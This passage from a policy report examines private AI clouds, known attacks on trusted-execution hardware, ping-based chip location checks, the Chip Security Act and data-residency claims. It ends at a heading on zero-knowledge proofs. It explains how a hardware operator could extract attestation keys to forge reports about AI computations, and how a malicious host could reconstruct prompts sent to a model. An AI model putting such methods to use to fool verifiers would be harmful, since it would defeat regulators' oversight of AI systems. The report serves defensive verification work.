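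These companies have commercial reasons to hesitate. Stored chats let them offer memory across conversations, investigate abuse and train new models, and they would lose much of this if they deleted everything. Apple and Meta built their private clouds for short tasks that need little history, such as summarising a message. Apple's new conversational agent suggests that the two kinds of product are becoming more alike, which could make chat services more private or private clouds less so.

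Smaller providers such as Cohere, Phala and Confidential.ai already sell confidential computing, mostly to business customers. The hardware is becoming easier to rent. InfoQ reports that Google Cloud has begun previewing confidential machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, a cheaper alternative to those with H100s.

A small provider that rents such a machine has an advantage over Google because no single company controls the whole chain. The provider writes the software, a cloud firm owns the building, and Intel, AMD or NVIDIA signs the evidence. But a small provider is less likely to be able to afford 100 days of consultants' time. Meta's experience suggests that a first version without a thorough outside review may contain serious mistakes, which a customer would not discover by checking the attestation.

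### Protection from the company itself

Apple, Google and Meta each supply their own phone software, and a company that wanted to read its users' questions could start by changing it. Dittmar and colleagues showed that outsiders can take this software apart and test it, but their results apply only to the versions they examined. NCC Group's review for Google did not cover the phone apps.

The company could also release harmful server software. Apple would have to list it publicly, and outsiders could examine it within 90 days. Meta would have to add it to Cloudflare's log, then either give it to researchers or explain why it had not. Google would only have to publish a hash. Apple and Meta would therefore run a real risk of being caught, while Google's users depended mainly on Google's internal controls at the time of the review.

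Tampering with the machines would leave less public evidence. Apple and Google could tamper through chips they design themselves. Meta would have to defeat AMD's or NVIDIA's protections, but it keeps the machines in its own buildings. For Apple's servers in Google Cloud, Google holds the machines and Apple controls the software, so each company has some ability to detect misconduct by the other.

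These protections also change what a court can obtain. If a company has no old chats to preserve, a court might instead order it to start recording, which would require a change to its software. With Apple's and Meta's designs, that change should appear in a log. Users would have some chance of learning about it, though possibly only after the recording had begun.

The table compares the services with an ordinary cloud chatbot. For Apple's servers in Google Cloud, it lists what Apple has promised, because some protections may not be in place yet.

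| Service | What users can check | What outside experts can check | Whom both must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, own servers | A log on the device of requests sent to the cloud | Published programs, some source code, the public log and the device's side of the protocol | Apple as chip designer, certificate issuer and maker of the device; the relay company |
| Apple, in Google Cloud | A message that a feature uses Google Cloud | Published programs and live servers in a research mode, once available | Apple for the software; Google for the premises; at least two hardware vendors not to collude |
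| Google Private AI Compute | A network log on Pixel phones | Published hashes; more only with access granted by Google | Google for the chips, the attestation check and the software; the relay companies not to cooperate with it |
| Meta Private Processing | An in-app report on requests | Server programs, if Meta accepts them as eligible researchers; hashes of models and instructions | Meta for the app, the models and the premises; AMD and NVIDIA; Cloudflare for the log; the relay company |
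| Ordinary cloud chatbot | That the connection is encrypted | Whatever the provider shows its auditors | The provider, its staff and its contractors |

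## The security record of trusted hardware

Private AI clouds depend on chips that keep data and signing keys secret from the people who run the machines. Auditors can find mistakes in how a provider uses those chips, as they did at Meta, but a flaw in a chip affects every service built on it. Researchers have been finding such flaws for nearly a decade.

A TEE is supposed to provide confidentiality (the operator can't read what is inside), integrity (the operator can't alter it) and truthful attestation. These can fail separately. A loss of confidentiality might expose a user's medical question. If someone obtains the keys that sign attestation reports, a machine with no protection can present a valid report, and the user's phone can't distinguish it from a report by a protected machine.

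### Intel SGX

Intel introduced SGX in 2015 for desktop computers, mainly so that film studios and other rights holders could run code that the computer's owner couldn't tamper with. Cloud companies then adopted it for servers, where many customers share a machine and the operator may be the adversary. From 2017 onwards, researchers published a series of attacks that let software on the same machine learn what SGX was protecting. Intel issued updates, but an update helps a remote user only if attestation reveals which machines lack it. In 2022 researchers found that machines with known flaws had kept their trusted status for months after the flaws became public. In 2024 a researcher affiliated with the security firm Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted SGX's root keys. Intel (2024) replied that the testers had physical access to the machines, which lacked the latest fixes.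 Intel (2026) gave a similar answer in April to his claim about another key, from an older line of low-power chips. It said that TDX was unaffected and that it would update its attestation service for those chips.

Intel plans to retire SGX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that the company would concentrate on TDX while supporting existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) attributes the decision to the needs of cloud computing and describes it as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies. The security records of TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP therefore matter more for new AI services than that of SGX.

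### The findings of autumn 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors. Other findings from earlier that autumn had applied only to older hardware. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the new attack exposed secret keys held inside Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including keys used for attestation. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker must also control the server's operating system. This requirement hinders an outside intruder but not the server's operator, who already has that control.

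The researchers defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, so when the processor's guarantee failed, the GPU's failed too. SecurityWeek reports that someone with the stolen keys could run AI work without any TEE protection.

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, but says the research does not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data, and gives the same reason for not planning a fix. AMD had taken the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, on a finding that affected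 both integrity and confidentiality. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google again used physical access to defeat up-to-date Intel and AMD servers, this time breaking the integrity of TDX as well.

### Advisories since then

Other flaws can be exploited without physical access. The table covers four advisories from 2026: Intel's *TDXRay* and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, and *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

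| Advisory | What could fail | Access needed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, April | Confidentiality of TDX | Control of the host's software | Software inside the TEE should prevent the leak |
| AMD, April | Integrity of SEV-SNP | Administrator of the host | Firmware update and new minimum versions for attestation |
| AMD, June | Integrity of SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Firmware update |
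| AMD, August | Control of the chip's security processor | Physical | Firmware update, although outside the promised protection |

Both companies generally repair flaws that let the host's software break into a TEE. Intel (2026) also released firmware updates in August for high-severity flaws in TDX. But users have to wait for these repairs to reach the servers. AMD released the server fixes for the April flaw in November and December 2025, about four months before it published the advisory. Operators that installed the update were protected from the flaw during those months, but there was probably no public notice that users' devices should refuse servers without the update.

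The *TDXRay* finding is the most directly relevant to AI services. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google reported that a malicious host could reconstruct what users had typed to a language model inside a TDX machine. Intel says that programs written according to its security guidance can prevent this. A user would then need to know that the provider's programmers had followed the guidance, which a matching measurement doesn't show. AMD's *SNPeek* points to new features in AMD's Zen 5 processors, but describes comparable leaks from SEV-SNP as already documented and out of scope, so physical access is not the only exclusion that matters.

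The connection between the user and the TEE can also fail. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A phone could check a report from a legitimate server and still end up encrypting its data for a compromised machine, because the report identifies the software but not the particular server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems. The IETF group standardising these connections has begun using formal verification, which checks a design mathematically.

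### What the vendors promised

The chip makers can point out that they had said publicly that their protections exclude physical attacks. AMD cites a technical paper that places such attacks outside SEV-SNP's protection. Intel likewise described physical attacks on SGX as "outside the scope of the boundary of protection", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*.

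The exclusion has engineering reasons. Early versions of SGX protected at most 256 MB of memory, but a server may need to protect terabytes, and the stronger encryption those versions used would slow it badly at that scale. In a comment on Schneier's post, Rob Stubbs argued that the main benefits of TEEs are protection from malicious code on the same system and evidence about which software is running. He thought that protecting a whole machine from physical attack would need anti-tamper mechanisms like those in hardware security modules, which banks and others use to guard keys.

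Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Cloud companies sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud company itself, which keeps the servers in its own buildings. Moore, a security veteran, made the same point to Goodin (2025) in the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Moore was surprised that Intel and AMD would put physical access out of scope "when it's the entire point".

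Companies' public statements gave customers good reason to expect more protection than the technical papers promised. Goodin quotes a post about TEEs for private chats in which Anthropic said the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". Cloudflare said AMD's memory encryption would protect data if someone stole a server. The researchers had not directly tested the AMD feature that Cloudflare uses, so its claim may be sounder than the others. But Goodin counted more than a dozen other organisations whose assurances he considered confusing, misleading or false.

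Vendors can reasonably argue that they never promised to stop someone who opens the server, but their critics have the stronger argument about how that limit was disclosed. A hospital or an app developer who reads only the cloud company's sales page won't see a limit described in a technical paper. If companies with large security teams overstated the protection, their customers were unlikely to correct them.

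### Who holds the machine

The importance of the exclusion depends on who is trying to deceive whom.

When a woman asks a cloud service about a lump in her neck, the people most likely to want her question include a hacker who breaks in over the internet and an engineer who looks through data from his desk. Neither touches the server, so the exclusion of physical attacks doesn't affect her protection against them. The company could open its own machines, but it would have to involve staff and risk its reputation. If the service also prevents attackers from targeting particular customers, opening one server would reveal questions from whichever customers it happened to serve. She is fairly well protected in practice, but her protection against the company depends partly on its reluctance to attack its own hardware, which a court or an intelligence agency could overcome.

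A regulator checking an AI lab is in a weaker position. Suppose the law allows the lab to run only approved models, and the lab submits attestation reports from its own data centre as evidence. The lab owns the servers, employs people who understand them, and can work on them undisturbed for years. It already has the data, so it gains nothing by breaking confidentiality. It would want a signing key, which it could use to produce reports about computations that never happened. A single key might be enough for a whole series of false reports, whereas someone stealing users' questions might have to open many servers.

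The regulator can also send inspectors, question employees and impose fines, and any employee who knows about a false report can expose it. Attestation can make lying more expensive and require more people to take part, which is useful if the regulator doesn't treat attestation as sufficient evidence by itself.

A state verifying a rival's claims lacks most of those powers. No court can compel a government to admit inspectors unless that government has agreed to obey the court, and an employee who revealed a secret training run might go to prison. The state being inspected may also have its own chip laboratories and intelligence services. University researchers did the work described above and published it, so a verifier should assume that a government could do at least as well in secret. In an arms-control agreement, as in the regulator's case, the prover holds the machine. Intel and AMD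 exclude that situation, but it is the one the verifier most needs to cover.

### Possible remedies

Cloud companies can restrict physical access with guards, cameras and locked racks. These measures help against a thief or a lone technician, but not against the operator, which employs the guards. A regulator or a foreign government would need its own inspectors, cameras or tamper-evident seals, and the reliability of the attestation would depend on how well those worked.

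An inventory of approved hardware, such as Meta's list of processors for WhatsApp or Apple's ledger of machines in Google Cloud, stops an attacker from impersonating the service with a key from an unlisted chip. Meta told Goodin that its protections would block such impersonation, but did not dispute that an attacker could extract secrets from the AMD hardware. An inventory can't stop an operator from extracting a key from a listed machine. A list would be more useful to a regulator if inspectors kept it themselves and examined some of the listed machines at random.

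Another option is to require evidence from at least two vendors' roots of trust, as Apple says it does in Google Cloud. The roots have to be independent in practice. NVIDIA has its own keys and certificates, yet its GPU attestation failed when Intel's and AMD's did because it relied on their processors. An operator with physical possession can also attack both chips. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a rival government might suspect that the US government could pressure all three.

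Vendors could withdraw compromised keys faster than Intel did with SGX. They can revoke one chip's certificate or raise the minimum firmware version that users' devices accept. Revocation works only after someone learns that the key has leaked, and an operator that extracted a key from its own server would have no reason to report it. Raising the firmware minimum cannot fix a weakness in the hardware. Rejecting every affected processor would also shut down honest operators, which gives vendors a reason to delay.

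New chips could extend the promised protection to physical attacks. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building such defences into its Versal Gen 2 line. These are programmable chips, not the EPYC server processors that run SEV-SNP. The announcement shows that AMD considers tamper resistance practical in some products, but it does not cover confidential virtual machines. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel's plans for TDX include trusted connections to other devices and quantum-resistant encryption, neither of which is mainly a defence against someone who opens the server. Even if both companies changed their server designs soon, data centres would keep using today's processors for years, so rules written now would have to work with those.

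## Checking where a chip or a computation is

An attestation report identifies the software on a machine but not the machine's location. Checking whether a server is in Frankfurt or a chip is still in Malaysia requires other evidence.

The demand for such evidence comes mostly from American export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions, often by selling the chips first to a shell company in a third country. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA chips into China. According to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS),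 the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. The article also describes a deal, first reported by Bloomberg, that moved more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It needs a chip that can sign messages and a landmark server, a computer whose position the verifier already knows. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, an example that the researcher Erich Grunewald uses in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The check has four steps:

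1. The landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The signal has to cover the distance twice, once in each direction, so the formula divides by two:

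distance ≤ speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300,000 km per second. If a verifier sends a signal to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km if the verifier can be sure the signal went by fibre.

| Round-trip time | Limit at the speed of light | Limit at the speed of signals in fibre |
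|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 50 ms | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |

Kuala Lumpur is almost 1,900 km from the island of Hainan in southern China. Light can't make that round trip in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within that time is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, whatever route the signal took. Seoul is only about 350 km from the nearest part of China, so a chip would have to answer a server there within about 2.3 milliseconds to prove the same thing. A reply that takes more than about 133 milliseconds doesn't rule out any location on Earth, because light could travel to the far side of the planet and back in that time.

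Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables bend around coasts and mountains, and every router adds a little delay. If a chip is 300 km from the server but its reply takes 8 milliseconds, the reply time shows only that the chip is within 1,200 km. Signing the reply also takes time, and each millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the limit. The verifier can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, since each valid reply sets a true upper limit. With several landmark servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

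### Farther away but never nearer

Whoever has the chip also controls the computer and cables around it, and can make the chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply or sending it on a detour. But nobody can make a signal travel faster than light, so delaying replies cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Kuala Lumpur.

Placing another computer next to the landmark server would not make the chip seem closer. Without the chip's key, that computer could not sign the random number, so it would have to forward the number to the chip and wait for the answer, which takes at least as long as asking the chip directly. It also couldn't collect signatures ahead of time, because the server picks a new number for every test.

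A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it has moved, since the network may be busy. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made a similar distinction in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Showing that a chip was outside a restricted country was easier than locating one that could be anywhere in the world, which still involved several unsolved problems. IAPS thought that chip companies should probably add the easier check as soon as possible.

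A smuggled chip will probably not respond. The regulator can learn something from this only if it has a list of the chips that should respond, so IAPS suggested combining the test with a central registry of each chip's buyer and intended location. But chips also stop responding when they break or sit in a warehouse, or when a data centre changes its network. Most unresponsive chips may have innocent explanations, but somebody still has to investigate them.

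The size of the circle also depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. Replies over the public internet usually take much longer than the physical minimum, so assuming a typical internet speed gives a smaller circle. However, IAPS warned that private fibre lines avoid much of the usual delay, so an owner with such a line could make a chip appear closer than it is. The fibre column in the table above also assumes that signals travel no faster than they do in fibre, but radio signals in air travel at almost the full speed of light. A verifier that uses the speed of light avoids this risk, but its circle is bigger and it may need more landmark servers near borders.

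### What the test assumes about the key

The test locates whatever holds the key. It locates the chip only if the key has never left it.

Smugglers have physical access to the chip, and researchers with such access have extracted attestation keys from other trusted hardware. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), point out that an adversary might be able to extract a GPU's key in the same way and compromise the location check. They propose identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint, a set of measurable characteristics of the individual chip, instead of by a stored key. In small-scale tests, their method recognised GPUs it had already fingerprinted with up to 100% accuracy. Before a regulator could rely on it, the method would need testing on many thousands of chips of the same model, and on chips that had aged or run hot.

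A leaked key does less damage to location checks than it would if an AI lab used it to forge reports about its computations. Each chip has its own key and the verifier expects a response from every chip, so a dealer with 8,000 smuggled chips would need to attack all of them. IAPS judged that a registry combined with location checks would make deception at scale impractical for most adversaries other than states. That seems right for an ordinary smuggling ring, but a government that wanted the chips badly enough could presumably pay for the attacks.

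### Other ways to locate a chip

Satellite positioning is much more precise, but the chip's owner can fake it. A GPS receiver works out its position from radio signals, and IAPS said that equipment costing about $200 could imitate them. GPS also works badly indoors, including inside data centres. Locating a chip from nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi routers has similar security problems and would usually require adding an antenna to the chip.

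Inventory software records which chip is in which rack. It is cheap, and companies with many chips want it anyway, but a regulator who relies on it is trusting the owner's records unless something independent confirms the entries.

The most direct evidence comes from an inspector who visits the building, where they can count the machines, read their serial numbers and question the staff. But inspections require staff time and travel, the host country has to allow them, and chips can be moved between visits.

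| Method | Precision | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | About 3–100 m | Signals that others can imitate, and the device's own report of them |
| Phone masts and Wi-Fi | About 50–500 m in cities | Public networks with weak security |
| Ping-based verification | About 10–1,000 km | The chip's key and the landmark servers |
| Inventory software | As good as the owner's records | The owner |
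| Physical inspection | The exact building | The inspector, and access to the site |

The figures for the first three methods come from IAPS. Ping-based verification is by far the least precise of the three. But a regulator enforcing export controls mostly needs to know which country a chip is in, so it can accept less precision in exchange for better protection against deception.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a broader assessment published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compared methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. CSET concluded that ping-based verification and physical inspection were the most feasible. It considered pings more robust than other kinds of geolocation, inventory tools, and inspections by mail or video. It also found pings more cost-effective than physical inspections and better suited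 to a growing number of chips, which makes sense because a landmark server can test one more chip at almost no cost, while every visit costs money. CSET therefore recommended a central ping-based system, with inspectors following up the leads it produced.

CSET described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had been more optimistic in 2024, estimating that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That figure is best read as an early estimate for the basic technology, because a system that also has to track chips through several owners and send people to investigate chips that don't respond will cost more.

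CSET was also more cautious about the benefits. It expected location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but said the methods had significant shortcomings that limited their value and had received too little attention. If each buyer reports on its own chips, the duty to report can get lost when a chip changes hands, and a dishonest owner has no reason to report itself. CSET therefore wanted a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, to know where every chip should be and check that it was there. It also recommended that an outside organisation certified by BIS run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chip designer that ran them would be looking for evidence against its own customers.

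### Demonstrations and NVIDIA's software

Modern GPUs can already sign a statement of their identity, which is the main thing the method requires of the chip. According to Transformer, companies already use the technology commercially, and developers have demonstrated it for AI security on NVIDIA's H100. The demonstrations are evidence that existing chips can be tested without a redesign, but weaker evidence of how the test would perform against an owner who wanted it to fail.

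Szkutak (2025), in *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl*, describes a December 2025 Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that NVIDIA had built technology that could show which country a chip was in. The software monitored computing performance, and the communication delay between servers also gave a rough idea of location. NVIDIA announced the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, the same month.

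On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive's Senate hearing, NVIDIA said it would require "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs, to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA said it would also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, notes that Bloomberg's reporters saw this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

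This is a real step, but its reach is limited because NVIDIA has sold millions of data-centre GPUs and the new requirement applies to only one type of customer. The companies that adopted the tool before it became compulsory presumably had the least to hide. In its announcement, NVIDIA did not explain how the tool determines location or what would stop a dishonest customer from giving it false information, so outsiders can't tell whether it is closer to a ping test or to inventory software. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that the company had deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

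### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress want to require location checks for exported chips. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and Senator Tom Cotton has a bill in the Senate. The text has since become longer and more flexible. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

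Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary of Commerce would have to begin studying possible "chip security mechanisms" on the day the law took effect, report to Congress within 210 days and publish proposed rules within 270. Within a year, every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country would need a mechanism for reliably verifying whether it had been illegally diverted. The final rules could also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to verify this or showed signs of tampering.

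The law's definition of a chip security mechanism includes ping-based location verification, periodic on-site audits, and periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, so pings would not be required. The statements could come from an American company or another body that the Secretary considers reliable, but an American company would have to show that it kept continuous and secure control of the chips. The Secretary could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. A large American cloud company might therefore meet the law with a signed statement about its data centre in Malaysia, while a little-known local firm nearby had to have its chips respond to pings from a landmark server. This is sensible if the American company is less likely to divert chips, but it means that two chips could both count as "verified" on very different evidence.

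The Secretary could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and others in the supply chain to provide this information. This record could become the registry that IAPS and CSET consider necessary.

The Secretary would have two years to assess whether the mechanisms needed strengthening, then up to two more to require better ones. A waiver would let the Secretary suspend the requirements if American chips were losing ground to foreign chips without such mechanisms, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

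Critics who want a stronger law have focused on the inspections and the deadlines. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, examined the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Rehman objected that its "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors came. The March version required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's text instead requires the mechanisms to be consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations, so the Secretary could weaken the requirement by recommending little.

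### Kill switches and backdoors

Opponents of the bill fear that chips able to report their location are one step from chips that can be turned off remotely. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists geofencing, which limits what a chip does inside or outside set boundaries, alongside satellite and ping-based tracking. But a ping test by itself only measures and reports.

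Huizenga's text of the bill says that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder how the chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. The text also does not direct the Secretary to require location features that need physical changes to the hardware. However, the clause does not ban kill switches, and another clause preserves the government's existing enforcement powers. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, therefore overstates what the text does when it argues in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The text does not cover chips inside the United States or chips that designers did not make or market for AI data centres.

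China was already suspicious on 31 July 2025, when its cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The CAIS Action Fund quotes NVIDIA's public position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

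The regulator gave no technical evidence in that statement, but American proposals give China some grounds for worry about future chips. The 2024 IAPS report described "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location nobody could verify, as a measure regulators might one day use. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and is a cosponsor of the bill, told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. IAPS stressed that the location methods it studied would let owners make checkable claims rather than let a regulator monitor them without their cooperation. A buyer in Beijing may find this less reassuring once a law makes cooperation a condition of sale and the landmark servers are under US government control.

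### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster has given a different account of NVIDIA's own opinion. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises a 12 November article in MIT Technology Review, in which he said the company's representatives had told him privately that they could technically do what the bill required. "They never put anything in writing," Foster said, but their reaction in discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not answer the magazine's request to confirm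 his account, so it rests on the memory of one politician who wants the bill to pass. It does fit other evidence. Independent experts had told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in NVIDIA's chips, and less than three weeks after Foster's interview NVIDIA made its own location tool compulsory for some customers.

The word "untested" is the strongest part of the association's complaint. Landmark servers have not yet had to check millions of chips in dozens of countries, including some whose owners are trying to hide them. CSET's proposal would address this by first letting each responsible company use the method it preferred, so that industry could develop and test different solutions. BIS would then decide whether to make one compulsory. Huizenga's text would allow such a trial, since it lets requirements vary. "Infeasible" is harder to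 defend, at least for the simple purpose of showing that a cooperative owner's chip is outside China.

Whether the Chip Security Act becomes law depends on the defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's reaction to a plan to add the Act and two other export-control measures to the defence bill. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In mid-November, Congress was still considering whether the Senate's version should include the chip measures, Newsroom America reports. Rehman, writing on 18 November, expected the final text in December. Foster has said he intends to introduce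 a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate and pass a check before connecting.

### Promises to keep data in a region

Cloud providers also make claims about location, usually called data-residency commitments, but they seldom offer physical evidence for them. When a hospital in Frankfurt buys a cloud AI service, it may choose a European region from a menu. The provider's software then sends the work there, and a contract commits the provider to keep doing so. An auditor may periodically examine the provider's settings and procedures. The hospital's computers connect to an internet address over an encrypted connection, but neither the address nor the encryption proves where the machine at the other end is.

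The wording of these commitments matters because data can be stored in one place and processed in another. A provider that promises only to store data in Europe could keep the hospital's files on a disk in Frankfurt and send a copy to a GPU on another continent whenever its European GPUs were busy. Different rules may apply to backups, error logs and temporary copies. Support staff abroad might also be able to open files that stay on the Frankfurt disk, unless the contract forbids it.

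Contracts are a more reasonable basis for trust here than in the chip trade. A European customer can sue a large cloud company, and a regulator can fine it, because it has offices, assets and a reputation to lose. A shell company that bought chips to resell them may no longer exist by the time anyone asks where they went. But customers can't enforce a contract if they don't know it was broken, and a hospital whose requests went to the wrong continent for an hour would probably never find out.

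In principle, the arithmetic of the ping test applies to a server as well as to an exported chip. If a machine answered a landmark server in Frankfurt within 1 millisecond, it would be within 150 km of that server, and therefore inside the European Union. That would be good evidence of where the machine that signed the reply was when it signed. It would not show where the backups are, and the hospital would also need proof that this machine was handling its requests.

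The location of data also doesn't determine which governments can obtain it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can require an American provider to hand over data under its control, even if it stores the data abroad. An American company that keeps all its data in Frankfurt, as promised, might still have to give some of it to a court in New York.

Location checks on chips could conflict with data-residency laws. Some countries restrict what information may leave their territory, and those restrictions might cover a report to BIS about who has which chips in a local data centre. Huizenga's text directs the Secretary to work out how the rules would apply in such countries and to allow some flexibility.

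### Remote users and copied models

A chip can stay where its export licence requires and still serve a customer the licence was meant to exclude. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass every location test, because a GPU in Kuala Lumpur still answers the landmark server from Kuala Lumpur when a developer in Shanghai rents it and sends it instructions over the internet.

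The US government regulates remote use through a separate Commerce Department rule. According to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires an export licence when companies in China and certain other places obtain large-scale AI computing through data centres in third countries. NVIDIA says it is applying the rule worldwide and wants Congress to write it into law.

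To comply with this rule, a cloud provider has to know who its customer is, which a ping can't reveal. The provider has to check company registrations, ownership and payments, and a customer barred from renting chips can conceal its identity by using an intermediary, much as smugglers use shell companies. BIS then has to trust the provider's records or audit them. Location data could make an audit more useful. If an inspector knows that a data centre has 5,000 working GPUs, the provider has to account for the use of all 5,000.

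Locating many chips also gives a rough idea of how much computing power is in one place. IAPS suggested that regulators could look for large clusters that might be training an AI model and roughly estimate the model's size. This is one reason proposals for international agreements include chip location. But a location check can't show whether a cluster is training a model or answering questions from millions of users.

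The check also doesn't detect data leaving the building. Anyone with access to a trained model's weights can copy them, and an ordinary business connection of one gigabit per second can send the 54 GB of a 27-billion-weight model abroad in a little over seven minutes. During the transfer, the chips that trained the model would still respond to the landmark server from Malaysia.

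## Proving which model ran and what data it was trained on

Location checks can't show whether a chip is running the advertised model or training one that nobody declared, so a verifier also needs evidence about the computation itself. Attestation provides some of this evidence, but only to people who trust the chip maker and whoever holds the machine. Researchers have been trying to replace some of that trust, either by using mathematics or by repeating part of the computation and comparing the results.

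Most of these methods begin with a commitment, a short value that the prover computes from a file and hands over before learning what the verifier will ask. Like a hash, the commitment exposes any later switch to a different file. A company can commit to a model's weights without showing them to anyone.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

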